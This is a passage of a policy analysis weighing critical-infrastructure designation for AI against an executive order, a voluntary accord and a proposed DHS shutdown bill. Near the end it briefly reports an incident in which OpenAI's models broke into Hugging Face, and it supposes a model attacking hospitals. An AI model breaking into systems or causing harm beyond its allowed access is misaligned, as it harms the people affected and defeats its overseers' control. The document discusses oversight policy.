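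The same report says designation would subject the AI sector to CIRCIA's reporting requirements, but the largest developers will probably have to report anyway. A company that mainly wanted to avoid reporting would therefore gain little by opposing designation.

### A first step to regulation

Opponents of regulation have good reason to think some supporters want more than voluntary help. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to have CISA create a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers. It would then work with companies on "enforceable security standards" for the whole supply chain. The American Security Project also wants federal security baselines for data centers.

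Under NSM-22, a lead agency that can't impose security requirements is supposed to draft a request to Congress for the power, so a sector that starts as a partnership could end up with rules. If AI were a sector, an official's job would include asking whether developers needed rules. Congress could ignore the request, but lawmakers are more likely to act on a finished proposal from an agency than to write one themselves.

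Blocking designation wouldn't prevent regulation. California passed its frontier AI law without a federal AI sector in place, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want Congress to impose security duties on companies like themselves. A lead agency for AI might improve those rules by first learning which defenses work. Companies that oppose any federal security rules have more reason to worry about the two developers' proposals than about designation.

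If designation is a first step to regulation, whether that is a drawback depends on how good the rules would be. A rule requiring every developer to use two-party control for its weights could stop a single bribed employee from copying them. A long checklist written for ordinary office networks could take security staff away from that kind of work. Designation would make both kinds of rule somewhat more likely, and which one developers got would depend heavily on the lead agency's expertise.

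### An empty label

The opposite complaint is that designation would do almost nothing. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) includes a warning that "policymakers trade substance for ceremony" if agencies like CISA lose capacity while data centers grow more important. Election offices, for example, lost much of their federal help in 2025 even though election infrastructure remained a designated subsector.

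Matt Wyckhouse, a security executive, told ClearanceJobs that a data center sector should focus on what he calls measurable assurance. Operators would have to show what technology they had installed, where it came from and whether it had known weaknesses. This is a useful test of any proposal, because an agency can announce a council or a plan without making servers harder to break into. But a voluntary sector couldn't make operators produce this evidence. Either Congress or large customers, through their contracts, would have to require it.

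Supporters can answer that designation helps secure funding. Once an agency is responsible for AI, its officials can include the work in their budget, and Congress can call them to a hearing if it goes badly. This is a fair point, since work is hard to fund when no agency is responsible for it, but the election sharing center's lack of funding shows that designation doesn't guarantee the money.

Besides designation, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pay for federal coordination and to fund grants for security technology that the market doesn't yet supply at a reasonable price. The grants would go through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder. Congress could fund them without designation, and they could do more than designation to protect model weights, because the most capable spies can get past the defenses that companies can buy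 today.

The objection that designation would be an empty label is strongest if a President designates AI without asking Congress for anything, and much weaker if the designation comes with staff, money and a specific job to do.

### Status and subsidy without duties

Critics on the left worry that designation would greatly benefit the industry while requiring little of it. Boguslaw argues that lobbyists want it to expand both government surveillance and the industry's funding. There is some evidence for his claim about funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports designation, says the lead agency could coordinate the use of the Defense Production Act, financing and faster permits to speed up construction.

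Most of those benefits would go to companies that build data centers, but other people could bear some of the burden. For example, large power transformers are hard to replace, and a town's utility might wait longer for one if the government used the Defense Production Act to put an AI data center's order first. People living near a proposed site could also have less time to object if agencies sped up its permits.

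Designation wouldn't automatically bring faster permits, loans or priority orders. Trump ordered faster permits for large data centers in July 2025, even though the list of critical infrastructure sectors didn't include AI. The Defense Production Act already covers the protection of critical infrastructure, which it defines by importance to the country rather than by the list of sectors. A designation would make it easier for officials to argue that an AI project qualified, but they would still need money and a legal basis for each loan or priority order.

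In their latest proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly ask for more duties than designation would impose, which doesn't fit well with the charge that developers want to escape duties. Anthropic's framework would not give companies immunity under state law for following federal rules, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. Both companies might lobby differently in private.

Critics are right that designation without conditions would give companies the prestige of being vital to the nation while leaving their security up to them. The government could meet much of this objection by attaching conditions to the benefits it offers. Where the law allows, an agency could require an independent security test before giving a developer financing or priority for scarce equipment. A developer could legally refuse the test but would lose the benefit.

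### The other routes

Three other federal efforts deal with frontier AI more directly. Each offers something that designation would not.

| Route | Position in December 2026 | What it offers that designation would not | What designation would offer that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | In force; companies take part voluntarily | Government tests of a model's hacking abilities before release; a clearinghouse for software flaws | A lead agency and plan for protecting developers |
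| White House Accord | Six companies have agreed; voluntary | Outside auditors and internal safety teams | A role for companies that didn't sign; a sector council |
| Shutdown bill | Proposed | Power to order a dangerous AI system shut down | Routine help before anything goes wrong |

### The June 2026 executive order

The executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 treats frontier models mainly as tools that could help or harm other organizations' security. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order calls this designation, but it applies to individual models and doesn't put their developers in a critical infrastructure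 sector.

A developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that some infrastructure operators can use the model for defense before attackers do. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory license for new models.

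Designation wouldn't give the government early access to models, because a lead agency has no right to see its sector's unreleased products. Companies can also refuse access under the order, but the order sets up a process for granting it. However, the order does little to stop spies from stealing model weights. It calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when a developer gives the government access, which is sensible because each additional group of users gives attackers another way in. But it doesn't make any agency responsible for the developer's own defenses at other times.

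The order's clearinghouse brings AI companies and infrastructure operators together to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes in a sensible order. The White House announced it on July 14 as Gold Eagle, with Mythos among the models it would use, according to S&P Global (2026). Frontier developers mostly provide help in this arrangement. Anthropic's model might help a rural hospital get a patch sooner, but Anthropic would benefit mainly when the flaw was in software it used.

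The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the clearinghouse overlaps with the AI sharing center the administration promised in 2025. It also lists confidentiality and liability as questions the order left open, and designation wouldn't settle them either.

### The White House Accord

The Accord addresses whether anyone outside a company checks its internal controls, which designation would leave alone. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

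Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors could start by learning how each company works, but they will have no common measure for judging its controls until the standards exist.

An auditor could do more than a sector council to secure model weights if the standards cover theft and the auditor can test the controls in person. A council relies on what companies choose to tell it, but an auditor with good access could check, for instance, whether a developer stops an engineer acting alone from copying a model. Agencies would have trouble enforcing the Accord directly, though consumer protection regulators might act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance.

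The Accord covers only companies that agreed to it. It would not cover the small laboratory with an unreleased model or a foreign-owned data center that stored a signatory's weights. A lead agency could offer help to both. It could also pass on a secret warning about a particular attacker, which a private auditor normally couldn't do.

### A power to shut systems down

In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". They cited the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

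If a developer's model were attacking hospitals and the developer refused to stop it, the bill would let DHS order the developer to do so. Designation can't create that kind of power, so a lead agency could only ask.

A shutdown order would be much less useful after a model is stolen. The developer could turn off its own copy, but a foreign intelligence service would keep running the stolen one. Preventing the theft takes the slower work of security tests, warnings and staff with security clearances, which designation might help with.

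The two approaches could also depend on each other. If a utility and several hospitals relied on the model that DHS wanted to shut down, the order could cause the disruption that critical infrastructure policy is meant to prevent. A lead agency that had mapped who used the model could tell DHS which services needed a replacement first, or whether the developer could cut off the dangerous uses and leave the rest running.

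A company might hesitate to tell CISA about a worrying flaw if DHS, CISA's parent department, could respond by shutting down the company's main product. Congress could reduce the conflict between these roles by limiting how DHS used what companies told CISA voluntarily, much as CIRCIA limits regulators' use of incident reports.

Other lawmakers would go further than the June order. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the framework that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced on July 21, with proposals on AI infrastructure, safety, competition, jobs and national security. If Congress made government access to frontier models compulsory, it would create a legal duty that no President could impose by adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors.
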